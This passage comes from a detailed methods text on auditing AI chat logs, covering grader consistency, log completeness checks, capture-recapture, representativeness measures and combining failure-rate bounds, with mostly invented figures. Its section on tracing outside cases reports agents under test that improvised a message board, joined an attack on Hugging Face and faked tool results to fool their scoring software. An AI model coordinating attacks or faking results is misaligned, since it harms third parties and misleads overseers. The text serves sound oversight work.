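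An auditor of chat logs can avoid this difficulty because a company can save the same conversation in two formats, whereas a person can't answer a survey question twice as if for the first time. The users, tasks and replies are then identical, so any difference in the grader's verdicts must come from the recording or from inconsistency in the grader. Grading some records twice in the same format measures this inconsistency.

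Failures are rare, so a random sample of conversations saved in both formats would contain few of them. Starting with the 40 confirmed failures from part A is more efficient. The auditor converts them to the API log's format, which removes whatever that log doesn't keep, and mixes them with harmless conversations in the same format. The auditor needs the harmless ones because missing information can also make a safe reply look unsafe.

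Suppose the grader recognises only 30 of the 40 failures in the reduced format and raises no extra false alarms. It would then miss about a quarter of the failures in the API log, and part C's true rate would be about 10 / 0.75, or 13.3 per 100,000. The difference between the two parts would break down as follows.

| Step | Change, per 100,000 | Rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Part A as measured | | 20 |
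| Part C's task mix | −12.5 | 7.5 |
| Behaviour in the product, and differences between users within each type of task | +5.8 | 13.3 |
| Failures hidden by the API log | −3.3 | 10 |

In this case the measured channel effect of 2.5 would be smaller than the actual difference in the product, because the recording partly cancels that difference. The correction is uncertain. With 30 out of 40, the grader could still recognise anywhere from 59% to 87% of failures, which would put part C's rate between about 11 and 17 before counting the uncertainty in the 10 failures.

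In the invented audit, the grader recognises 39 of the 40. The way conversations were recorded therefore explains little of the difference, and the auditor keeps the rate of 10 for part C. The test is still limited because all 40 failures came from the consumer app. Failures in business software may depend more on tool results or long instructions, so incomplete records may hide more of them. The auditor could test this by asking a few business customers to keep full records alongside the usual ones for a week.

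### Rerunning a model outside its product

To test whether a product changes the model's behaviour, the auditor can take prompts from one channel and have the model answer them again with the other product's system prompt and tools. If the rerun reproduces the product accurately, a difference in the failure rate comes from the system prompt and tools. Saving a conversation in two formats can't test this, because both copies contain the same replies.

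Williams and colleagues found that this condition can fail badly. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies to prompts from its own users, so the model and the prompts both matched real use. Apart from chance, any gap between the failure rates in the rerun and the real ones had to come from differences between the test environment and ChatGPT. To measure the error from out-of-date prompts separately, they compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to prompts from users of the earlier GPT-5.2.

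The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The actual worst prediction, for how often the model used its web browser as a calculator, was off by a factor of 21. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11, so assuming no change would have given a much better forecast.

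Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. The forecast rate for a related failure, lying about tools, was 198 per 100,000, close to the real rate of 207. This match is limited evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because errors from the environment and from old prompts can partly cancel each other out.

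Coding agents are harder to rerun because a tool's response depends on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw one real and one simulated ending and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

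GPT-5.4's failure rates in the simulation were also similar to those in real sessions, which matters more to an auditor than whether the judge could tell the two apart. But the sessions came from a subset for which OpenAI had the complete code. The auditor of part C would need similar access to each customer's files and tools, so this kind of test is practical only for a few large customers that agree to help.

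### Ratings from users

Conversations that users rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down are another source of logs, and companies sometimes keep them after deleting the rest. *Who's in Charge?* used 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 to study changes over time, because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for too short a time to show them. About 80% of the ratings were positive.

In August 2025, roughly 1% of the rated interactions contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief because of the model, compared with 0.048% of the study's random sample from December. These rates do not show that rated conversations are 20 times as dangerous, and the researchers warn against comparing absolute rates between the two sources. Users chose which conversations to rate, and the dates differ. The rated records include only the messages before the one the user rated, and the researchers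 removed images from them. Nobody graded the same conversations in both forms, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

User ratings can also lead an auditor to the wrong conversations. Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, and to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. They gave a lower share than average when they had acted on the model's advice and regretted it. A search of thumbs-down conversations would therefore find failures that users noticed but miss many cases of flattery.

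Selection can change a rate substantially. As an invented example, suppose users of part A rate 1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of those with a failure. About 500,000 rated conversations would then contain 500 failures, a rate of 100 per 100,000 instead of 20. If users rated only 0.5% of the conversations with failures, perhaps because they didn't notice anything wrong, the rate would be 10. Auditors could correct for this with weights if they knew the chance of a rating for each kind of conversation. But if users rated 5% of the conversations with failures, only about two of the 40 failures in the random sample would be rated, far too few to estimate that chance.

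In rated conversations, the trend in a rate is safer to use than the rate at any one time, but it can still mislead. The rates in *Who's in Charge?* rose over the year, especially after May 2025. Conversations on high-risk subjects such as mental health became more common, but the rates within those subjects also rose, so the change in subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. The people who gave ratings may also have changed. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users had less reason to complain about them, which would have increased the share of ratings given to other kinds of conversation even if nothing else had changed.

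### People who use two channels

Each conversation passes through one channel, so an auditor can add the failures in parts A and C without counting any of them twice. Adding the number of people who encountered a failure in each part could count someone twice, because the same person may use the consumer app at home and a business product at work.

The statistician H. O. Hartley published a solution in 1962 for surveys that sample from two overlapping lists. It divides people into those on only the first list, those on only the second and those on both. Each sample provides its own estimate for the people on both lists, and Hartley's method takes a weighted average of the two:

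total = app only + *p* × (both, from the app sample) + (1 − *p*) × (both, from the API sample) + API only,

where *p* is a number between 0 and 1. Whatever its value, people on both lists count once in total.

Suppose 10 million people used the app during the week and 2 million used business products through the API, with 1 million people counted in both groups. The auditor samples 100,000 people from each list and reads all their conversations from that week in both channels.

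| Group | Sampled from | People sampled | People with a failure | Weight | Estimated people with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App only | App list | 90,000 | 36 | 100 | 3,600 |
| Both | App list | 10,000 | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Both | API list | 50,000 | 42 | 20 | 840 |
| API only | API list | 50,000 | 20 | 20 | 400 |

The last column adds up to 5,440 people, which counts those on both lists twice. The best value of *p* gives more weight to the more precise estimate. The two samples contain 10,000 and 50,000 people who are on both lists, so *p* should be about one sixth. The combined estimate for these people is 600/6 + 840 × 5/6, or 800, and the total is 4,800 out of 11 million people, or about 44 per 100,000. With *p* at one half, the total would be 4,720. The auditor should choose *p* before seeing the results, because it affects the answer.

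The method requires the auditor to know which people appear on both lists. Matching people this way is feasible for a company's own products. For a survey of its users, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person across its chat, office and coding products. Matching is much harder for business traffic, where the company may see only the customer's account and not the employee or patient who typed the question. Each time the auditor misses a match, they count one person as two.

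The auditor must also read a person's conversations in both channels, whichever list the person came from. Suppose the failures among people on both lists were split evenly between the channels, and the auditor read only the app conversations of those sampled from the app list and only the API conversations of those sampled from the API list. Both samples would give an estimate of about 400 affected people in this group instead of 800. Because the two estimates would agree, the results would not reveal the mistake.

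## Checking that the log is complete

The inventory lists the conversations that the company knows are missing, but others can go missing without anyone noticing. For example, an update might change the format of the app's records so that the storage software rejects them.

Reading more of the log can't reveal such a loss, so tests for it start from something outside the log. Financial auditors face the same problem with a company's books. According to AS 2315, the US standard on audit sampling, an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and should draw from a source that would include them. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor starts from shipping documents and checks that each shipment appears in the sales ledger.

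Another US standard, AS 1105, covers information that the company supplies. The auditor should test whether the information is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The international standard ISA 500 has a similar requirement. For a chat log, a control might be an alarm that sounds when the servers send more replies than the log receives. The auditor can test the alarm by switching off part of the logging in a trial system. Testing the control takes less work than checking the log itself, but it covers only the kinds of loss that somebody anticipated.

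### Comparing the log with independent totals

*Reconciliation* means comparing the number of records in the log with a total from another system. Companies count the tokens (fragments of words) that their servers generate, the requests they bill for and the users active each day.

In the invented week, parts A and B together contain 70 million consumer conversations with about eight replies each, or 560 million replies. Suppose the servers sent 564 million. The overall gap of 0.7% is small enough that a few timeouts could explain it, but the gap varies by country and day.

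| Consumer replies | Sent, millions | In the inventory, millions | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, whole week | 564 | 560 | 0.7% |
| All countries except Brazil | 529 | 529 | 0% |
| Brazil, whole week | 35 | 31 | 11% |
| Brazil, Thursday | 5 | 1 | 80% |

The whole gap comes from one day in Brazil, when about 500,000 conversations disappeared. The auditor should make the same comparison for each product, since a fault in the phone app would be hard to see in a total that includes the website.

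Matching totals don't prove that the log is complete. A log that has lost 3% of its conversations and stored another 3% twice will have the right total, so the auditor should remove duplicates before counting. Counting tokens as well as conversations also helps. If the storage software drops very long conversations, the log might be missing 1% of conversations but 10% of tokens.

The totals rarely cover exactly the same tokens, because servers also generate tokens for the company's own tests, retries after errors and automatic chat titles. The auditor has to estimate and subtract these, so the company can easily attribute any gap to them. A difference of 3% in every country on every day probably does have such a cause, but a sudden jump is more likely to come from lost records.

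Some totals depend on the log. A dashboard of active users may use the same stream of records, so a fault in that stream would remove people from both. Billing is a better check for business traffic, because the company loses money if it counts too few requests and customers complain if it counts too many, but it doesn't cover free users. For part C, the auditor can also ask some customers how many requests they sent, because a company that wanted to deceive the auditor could alter its own totals but not its customers' records. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask a bank to confirm a company's balance.

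Logs and totals can disagree even when no one is being deceptive. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. A single reply may involve a model on one server, a safety classifier on another and a search tool run by another company, each with its own records. When many agents work at once, communication delays make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant. The report collects the views of practitioners and researchers and doesn't measure how many records companies lose this way.

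Rao and colleagues also cite work showing that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information, and that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent them from sharing logs. The auditor should therefore reconcile each component's log separately. In the pharmacy example, the app's log could contain every conversation while the search tool's log lacked a tenth of the errors. Telemetry, the data that software sends back about its own operation, could supply some of the totals, and participants in the workshops thought that companies made too little use of it.

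### Planting known conversations

Reconciliation can't show whether a particular conversation reached the log. To test that, the auditor can have some conversations with the assistant, keep copies and later look for them in the log. If the log contains 930 of 1,000 planted conversations, it captures about 93% of similar conversations, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 95%. If the auditor plants 300 and finds them all, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is about 1%, by the 3/*n* rule.

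The auditor should spread the planted conversations across products, countries, days, lengths and subjects, because 300 chats typed into the website provide no evidence about the phone app. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 were about recipes and office work, and the log contains all of them. The other 500 mentioned self-harm, and the log contains 430 of those. The overall capture rate is still 93%, but the rate for the conversations that the audit is about is 86%. The cause might be a filter that moves sensitive chats to a restricted store. If the log lost failed conversations at the same rate, part A's measured 20 failures per 100,000 would correspond to a true rate of about 23.

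A company could pass this test by recognising the auditor's accounts and making sure to log their conversations. Accounts that are a week old and share a network address are easy to spot. The conversations are much harder to find if the auditor pays ordinary users to hold them from their own accounts. The company should also hand over its dated list of conversation identifiers before it learns which ones the auditor planted. If the auditor instead asks for the conversations one by one, the company can search its backups for any missing from the log.

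The auditor knows what happened in each planted conversation, including which file the user attached and which tool failed, and can check whether the record contains it. Planting a few conversations in temporary mode is also useful. These should not appear in part A. If they do, the inventory is wrong and the company may be breaking a promise to its users.

The auditor has to remove the planted conversations from the log before drawing the sample. Otherwise, with a selection chance of 1 in 250, about four of the 930 planted conversations would be among the 200,000 sampled. If the auditor had written them to provoke failures, they could raise the failure count from 40 to 44.

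### Tracing outside cases back to the log

User complaints, incident reports, court filings and donated histories contain real conversations that the auditor can look for in the log. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used this method on transcripts of AI agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined an incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began to communicate through a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with transcripts that OpenAI had selected. If the transcripts were complete, they would include the author of every message.

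On their second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 random messages, 15 of which were about the attack, and found an author for only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, linked another six to an agent in the set, and found no author for the last one.

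The researchers concluded that the agents in the larger set had written well over 95% of the messages. With one message in 100 untraced, the missing share could by chance be as high as about 5%. The set contained a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps or stopped early. An auditor should report separately how many conversations are in the log and how many of those are complete.

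A failed search doesn't prove that a record is missing. When OpenAI looked more carefully for the writers of the original 15 messages, it found six instead of three. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for most of their searching and describe the agents as often unreliable. To measure this kind of error, an auditor can include some cases known to be in the log and count how many the search finds.

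The outside list limits what tracing can detect. OpenAI chose the larger set by searching for the board's name, and the researchers tested it with messages from the same board, so an agent that communicated only elsewhere would have been missing from both the set and the test. The researchers looked for other channels and concluded that these probably carried a small minority of the communication.

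A log can also contain false records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the software that would score their work. Someone chatting with an assistant can't normally alter the company's log, but an agent with access to the company's systems might. For agents, the auditor should therefore compare some transcripts with the tools' own records.

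In the invented audit, suppose the auditor collects 80 dated complaints about advice on self-harm. Twenty come from users who had opted out or deleted the chat, so part A should not contain those chats. It contains 57 of the other 60, which suggests a capture rate of 95%, with an interval of about 86% to 99%. The true rate could be lower if the company takes special care to preserve chats that users have complained about, or higher if some users gave the wrong date or edited their screenshots. Donated histories are a better test because they also include conversations that nobody complained about.

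### Estimating what both lists missed

An auditor can use two incomplete lists of failures to estimate how many failures are on neither list. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. A biologist marks some of the fish in a lake, releases them and later checks what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose a search of a year's logs finds 120 conversations in which the assistant recommended an unsafe dose of a certain medicine. Reports from users and doctors contain 50 such cases, of which 30 are also among the 120. The logs therefore caught 30 of the 50 reported cases, or 60%. If they caught 60% of all cases, the total is 120 / 0.6, or 200. In general,

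estimated total = (cases in the logs × cases in the reports) / cases in both.

The two lists contain 140 different cases. The estimated total is about 200, with a 95% interval of roughly 160 to 235, so about 60 cases are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that a case in the logs is no more likely than any other to be in the reports. This is often untrue of failures, because graders and users both notice obvious mistakes more easily than subtle ones. In the table below, the true total is 410.

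| Unsafe doses | True number | In the logs | In the reports | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too high | 60 | 45 | 36 | 27 |
| Slightly too high | 350 | 75 | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 410 | 120 | 50 | 30 |

The bottom row has the same three counts as before, so the formula again gives 200, less than half of the true number. Most of the overlap comes from the obvious cases, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. The formula gives the correct numbers, 60 and 350, when applied to each row separately. But the auditor has to know that dose size matters, and an estimate that depends on three overlapping cases is very imprecise.

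The lists can also overlap too little. If 10 of the 30 users on both lists had deleted their chats after reporting them, the logs would contain 110 cases and the overlap would be 20, giving an estimate of 275. Matching errors have a similar effect: an auditor who failed to recognise five of the 30 shared cases would estimate 240.

With a third list, such as cases from donated histories, the auditor can estimate how strongly two of the lists depend on each other, although this still requires an assumption about all three together. The estimate leaves out failures that had no chance of being on any list, however many lists there are. For example, it misses failures in a companion app on another company's cloud if users have nowhere to report them and the auditor can't see the app's log.

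### Comparing the sample with outside benchmarks

A complete log may still have an unusual mix of users. The auditor can compare that mix with the company's account totals, surveys of chatbot users or outside figures such as Microsoft's population estimates.

Survey researchers summarise the imbalance with an *R-indicator*, short for representativeness indicator. It is based on how much the chance of being in the data varies between groups:

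R = 1 − 2 × *S*,

where *S* is the standard deviation of that chance across the whole population. *S* can't exceed 0.5, so R lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means that every group has the same chance.

Suppose that 50 million of the 70 million consumer conversations come from free accounts and 20 million from subscribers. The auditor can read 45 million (90%) of the free-account conversations and 5 million (25%) of the subscriber conversations. *S* is then 0.29 and *R* is 0.41, a sign of serious imbalance. *R* would be 1 if the auditor could read the same share of each group, whether that share was 71% or 5%, so *R* is of little use without the coverage figure.

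Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a different measure, which compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the population. They add up the absolute differences, halve the sum and subtract it from 1. Free accounts make up 90% of the readable conversations but 71% of all consumer conversations, while subscribers make up 10% and 29%. The log therefore scores 0.81, which counts as excellent on the scale Hadfield and Konya suggest, even though its R is only 0.41.

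The scores differ because R measures how unequally the groups were included, while the index measures how far the resulting mix is from the target. Hadfield and Konya recommend also reporting the effective sample size, since having too few people from a group harms precision more than having too many. Weighting a sample of 200,000 to correct the balance between free accounts and subscribers would make it about as informative as a sample of 145,000.

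Either score can look good if the auditor compares only a few broad groups. In seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an international survey about AI with about 1,000 people per round, the index averaged 0.99 for gender but 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would have scored only about 0.79 on those combinations. An auditor should therefore choose the groups before calculating the score and publish the list.

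Neither measure can detect conversations that are missing because of their content. If users deleted half of all failed conversations, the share of readable conversations would hardly change in any group, and R could still be close to 1. R also gives an upper limit on the possible error from the imbalance, but this limit is far too loose for rare failures. In the example, the limit is about 730 per 100,000, while the gap between part A's rate and the rate for all consumer conversations is about 11 per 100,000.

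### Who draws the sample

The auditor should draw the sample, using a list that the company has already fixed and a random seed that neither of them chose. If the company knew the seed in advance, it could work out which conversations the sampling program would select and remove the embarrassing ones. The seed could come from a regulator or from public lottery numbers drawn on an agreed date. The auditor then runs the program and keeps the seed and the list.

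The company may be unable to produce some of the selected conversations. Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, an auditor who can't examine a selected item or test it in another way has to treat it as an error. If 30 of the 200,000 conversations were missing, this rule would raise failures from 40 to 70 and the rate from 20 to 35 per 100,000. Most of the missing conversations are probably harmless, so 35 is too high as an estimate. That rate is still useful as an upper limit, because counting missing conversations as failures prevents a company from improving its result by losing records.

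EU Delegated Regulation 2024/436 includes sampling rules for the yearly independent audits that the Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms and search engines. The auditor must choose a sample that represents the evidence and is large enough to support a conclusion with reasonable assurance. Where relevant, the auditor must also consider the length of the audit period, changes to the service or its context during it, personalisation by algorithms, and particular groups such as minors. The regulation sets no minimum sample size and has no rule about who holds a random seed.

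These requirements would count against a chat log sample that covered only one week in a year with three model updates, or that left out teenagers. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Evaluators of AI models have mostly had to negotiate access with the companies.

### The terms given to embedded evaluators

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, covers work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models.

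The table compares three of the arrangements. It draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
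|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations, and transcripts from training and evaluation runs |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
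| What the evaluator can disclose | Its scope and access, and objections to redactions | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

None of these is an audit of a random sample of users' conversations. The work at OpenAI concerns models during training and internal use, and Transluce will read transcripts from training and test runs. METR's access to users' conversations at Anthropic is unclear. NDTV reports that customer data is off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says only that Anthropic can redact it from reports. The difference matters because an evaluator who can read conversations but not publish them can still measure a failure rate.

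Limits on assessors' contact with staff could make gaps in a log harder to find. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It also quotes a critic who says no assessor can read the company's internal messages. An engineer who knew of a second log, or of a week when the first one failed, might never get to tell the assessors. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

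OpenAI also has a say in the scope of the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment there is narrower than METR had proposed. The earlier Hugging Face investigation shows why an evaluator needs to be able to ask for more. Reuters reports that the researchers received the more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

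Evaluators may also hold back to keep their access. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill could feel the same pressure when deciding how prominently to report a gap in its logs.

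Redaction could affect completeness tests in particular, because companies often treat the number of tokens they serve as a trade secret. OpenAI removed some quantities from the Hugging Face report, citing intellectual property. The auditor of the invented assistant can avoid most of this problem by agreeing beforehand to publish percentages instead of totals, such as the 80% of replies missing from Brazil on Thursday.

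## Combining the parts into a stated range

The auditor now has measured failure rates for parts A, B and C and an assumed range for part D. The range they can state for the whole assistant depends on what they assume about the conversations nobody graded. Starting with no assumptions lets readers see how much each later assumption narrows the range.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

Suppose the auditor had only part A's log. Part A holds half of the conversations, and they fail at a rate of 20 per 100,000, so it adds 10 per 100,000 to the overall rate. The overall rate would be 10 per 100,000 if none of the missing conversations failed and 50,010 if all of them did. The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) notes that the distance between the two limits equals the missing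 share, here 50%, however many conversations the auditor reads.

The lower limit is still useful. The overall rate is at least 10 per 100,000, or at least 7 after allowing for sampling error in part A. If the company had advertised a rate below 5, part A's log would be enough to refute it. The upper limit has no practical use because it assumes, implausibly, that every missing conversation contains unsafe advice about self-harm.

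For common outcomes, both the lower and upper limits can be informative. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) describes a 1993 survey of 6,136 Edinburgh students, of whom 37.6% declined to say whether they had ever had sex. Of those who answered, 73.2% said yes, so the share among all students surveyed was between 46% and 83%. The paper then adds assumptions about how strongly refusing could be linked to the true answer. Under these assumptions, which account for nearly all of the improvement, the largest error was about three times the standard error, or roughly 2 percentage points.

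The statistician William Cochran helped propose similar worst-case calculations in 1954 but later judged the results too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range is an honest report of what the data can support. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range but make it less believable, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Cochran was right that a regulator can't do much with a range of 10 to 50,010, but an auditor who publishes only a narrow range hides how much of it depends on judgement.

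*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) uses a US election poll from the summer of 2024 to show the effect of different assumptions. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses, a response rate of 1.4%.

| Assumption about people who didn't respond | Estimated support for Donald Trump |
|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as those who did | 54.4% ± 2.5 |
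| None | 50.1% ± 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower | 49.5% ± 5.1 |

The first margin is a conventional 95% margin and the others are worst-case typical errors, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, the same 1,532 answers can show Trump clearly ahead of Joe Biden or level with him, depending on the assumption. Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" that includes error from nonresponse.

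### Adding up the four parts

The auditor combines the parts by multiplying each part's failure rate by its share of the traffic and adding the results. The rate for part B comes from the automated count that the company permitted, the rate for part C from business customers who agreed to grading, and the range for part D from a comparison with part C. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Share of traffic | Failures found | Rate per 100,000 | Contribution to overall rate | Sampling variance of contribution |
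|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40 in 200,000 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| B | 20% | 12 in 20,000 | 60 | 12 | 12.0 |
| C | 20% | 10 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 10% | None graded | 5 to 30 (assumed) | 0.5 to 3 | |
| Whole assistant | 100% | | | 24.5 to 27 | 14.9 |

The overall rate is therefore 24.5 to 27 per 100,000, before allowing for sampling error. An auditor who reported part A's rate for the whole assistant would have understated the overall rate by 4.5 to 7 per 100,000.

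The standard error of each contribution is the part's share times the square root of its failure count, divided by its sample size. For part B, this is 0.2 × √12 / 20,000, or about 3.5 per 100,000. Because the samples are independent, the auditor adds the squares of the standard errors to get 14.9, then takes the square root to get an overall standard error of 3.9. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from 24.5 and adding 1.96 standard errors to 27 gives a range of about 17 to 35 per 100,000. A method suited to small counts gives about 18 to 37.

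Part B has a fifth of the traffic but accounts for about 80% of the sampling variance, because its rate is based on only 12 failures. If the company let the auditor grade 80,000 conversations from part B instead of 20,000 and the rate stayed the same, the overall standard error would fall from 3.9 to 2.4 and the range would narrow to about 20 to 32. Reading another 600,000 conversations from part A would reduce the standard error only to 3.6.

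Even if the auditor graded every conversation in parts A, B and C, the assumption about part D would still leave a range 2.5 per 100,000 wide. Without that assumption, the combined estimate would run from 24 to 10,024 per 100,000, so the narrow range depends on the judgement that part D is fairly similar to part C.

The calculation also assumes that part C's zero-retention customers have the same rate as the customers who agreed to grading. If the zero-retention customers' rate were anywhere from 5 to 20 per 100,000, the combined estimate would be 24.2 to 27.6. With sampling error included, the range would still round to 17 to 35.

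### What a large, non-random log is worth

The earlier formula, the missing share times the difference in failure rates, gives the size of the error from using part A alone. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the same error in a form that allows a comparison with a random sample:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and *ρ* is the correlation between being in the data and having the outcome. *ρ* is zero if failed conversations are as likely as others to be in the log, and negative if they are less likely.

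Suppose the assistant's true rate is 26 per 100,000, and reading all 50 million conversations in part A would give a rate of 20 per 100,000. The error is then −6 per 100,000, or −0.00006. Half of the conversations are in the log, so the middle term is 1. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.0161 here. Dividing −0.00006 by 0.0161 gives a *ρ* of about −0.0037.

The *effective sample size* in this setting is the size of the random sample from the whole population that would have the same typical error. (For weighted samples, the same term described only the loss of precision from unequal weights.) It is approximately

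*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*²,

which comes to about 72,000. Reading all 50 million conversations in part A is therefore as accurate as reading 72,000 drawn at random from all four parts. The auditor's sample of 200,000 from part A is worth about 57,000, so reading the other 49.8 million would add very little. The 320,000 conversations graded across parts A, B and C are worth about 170,000, provided the assumption about part D is roughly right.

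Correlations with rare outcomes can't be large, so a correlation of −0.0037 can still matter. Even if every failed conversation were missing from the log, *ρ* would be only −0.016. Meng also shows that, for a given *ρ*, the ratio of the error to the ordinary standard error grows with the square root of the population size. With 100 million conversations, an error of 6 per 100,000 is about 37 times the standard error for a random sample as large as part A.

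The auditor can't estimate *ρ* from the log, because every conversation in it was recorded. Meng suggests using values from similar past cases. In a large survey before the 2016 US election, *ρ* for support for Trump was about −0.005. At that value, an estimate from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Similarly, an auditor who has once graded part B could use the result as a rough guide in a later year when the company refuses permission.

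### The vaccine surveys and the replies to them

Researchers can rarely measure this kind of error, but Bradley and colleagues could compare the American vaccination surveys of 2021 with official counts. By May, the survey of Facebook users overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, overestimated it by 14 points. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate, based on 250,000 responses a week, was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

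The Household Pulse survey overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May, even after it was weighted to match the population's education and race. The panel of about 1,000 people did well, but two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

The Facebook survey's designers replied that they had built it to detect trends and compare places. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. They also showed that *ρ* can rise even if nobody becomes more or less likely to respond. If vaccinated people are always more likely to respond than unvaccinated people, *ρ* grows as more people get vaccinated.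 So an auditor who sees *ρ* change between two models can't conclude that the logging has changed.

Their other objection is that the calculated *ρ* includes errors in the answers. They imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a random sample claims to be vaccinated. The calculated *ρ* would then be large even though the selection was perfect. In a safety audit, failures that the grader misses would have the same effect.

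Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, tested the claim about trends. In a typical week, the Facebook survey estimated the level of vaccination in the United States only as accurately as a random sample of 15 people would, but it estimated the change from the previous week as accurately as a random sample of about 10,000. In India, the equivalent sample sizes were 2 and about 1,900, from roughly 25,000 responses a week.

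This can be true even though Bradley and colleagues found that the survey overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. The American weekly change was typically off by 0.7 points. Errors of that size in the same direction add up to about 10 points over 14 weeks, and the survey's error did grow by roughly that much. An auditor can therefore use part A to see whether failures jumped after an update, as long as the kinds of people who opt out did not change at the same time, but it is less reliable for measuring a trend over a whole year.

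The direction of the error can also change over time. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates. Seven of the eight early surveys underestimated the rate, but most of the later ones overestimated it.

### Testing the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under different assumptions about the missing data. The simplest version assumes that the rate among missing cases is a multiple, *λ*, of the rate among observed ones. *Estimating Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Ohio* (2020) did this for people who declined to take part in an antibody survey. With only part A's log, the assistant's overall rate would be 10 + 10*λ* per 100,000, or 40 if *λ* is 3.

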